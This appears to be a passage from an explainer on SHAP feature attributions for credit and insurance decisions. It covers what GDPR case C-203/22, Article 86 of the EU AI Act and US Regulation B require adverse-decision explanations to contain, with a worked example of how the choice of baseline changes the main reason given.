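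One of its examples for customers leaves out whether each factor raised or lowered the price. In the example, SHAP could be used to tell a driver that their premium depended mainly on driving history (40%), type of vehicle (30%) and location (20%). Those percentages would result if, compared with the average premium, driving history added $200, the vehicle saved $150, location added $100 and everything else added $50, since the amounts total $500 when their signs are ignored. The driver might then look for a car that is cheaper to insure, although the current one already lowers the premium. The original scores would have prevented this mistake without any extra queries to the model.

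### What the law asks an explanation to contain

A supervisor can ask for more information if an explanation is unclear, but a refused customer often has to rely on what the law requires the company to provide.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

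The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A list of SHAP scores does not provide this information, although the company could find the result of any particular change by querying the model.

It is less clear what the words "actually applied" require for a large language model. If they require an account of the internal computation, neither SHAP nor a counterfactual can provide one. But the court's suggestion of telling customers how different data would have changed the result concerns only inputs and results, which implies that accurate information about the model's behaviour can sometimes be enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may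 see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. SHAP scores might help explain the main elements if the decision closely followed the model's output, but they cannot show what role the system played. To understand that role, an applicant would need to know, for instance, whether a loan officer reviewed the system's estimate and could overrule it, and whether the lender applied other rules afterwards.

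The act's original timetable made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the chapter affected by the delay. The date from which applicants can rely on Article 86 is therefore open to dispute.

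American law requires an explanation closer to a list of feature scores. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. A lender could therefore list the few features with the most negative SHAP scores, without the numbers.

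The reasons must still be factors that the lender actually considered, so the choice of SHAP version matters. The version that keeps correlated features together can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses, and a lender that listed that feature in its notice would give a false reason. A language model's explanation of its own answer carries a similar risk, since it may include a factor that didn't influence the answer.

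The baseline can also change which reason comes first. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons for a refusal based on a credit score, which are to compare the applicant with everyone who applied or with people who only just passed. Suppose a model's estimate rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income and falls by 0.04 for every late payment. The applicant earns $38,000 and has made three late payments.

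| Comparison group | Group's average income | Group's average late payments | Score for income | Score for late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $50,000 | 2 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Applicants who only just passed | $40,000 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The main reason for refusing the loan is income when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but late payments when the comparison is with those who only just passed. Both lists of reasons are faithful to the model, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to reapply, because it shows where they fall short of people the lender accepted. The applicant cannot tell from the notice which comparison the lender made.
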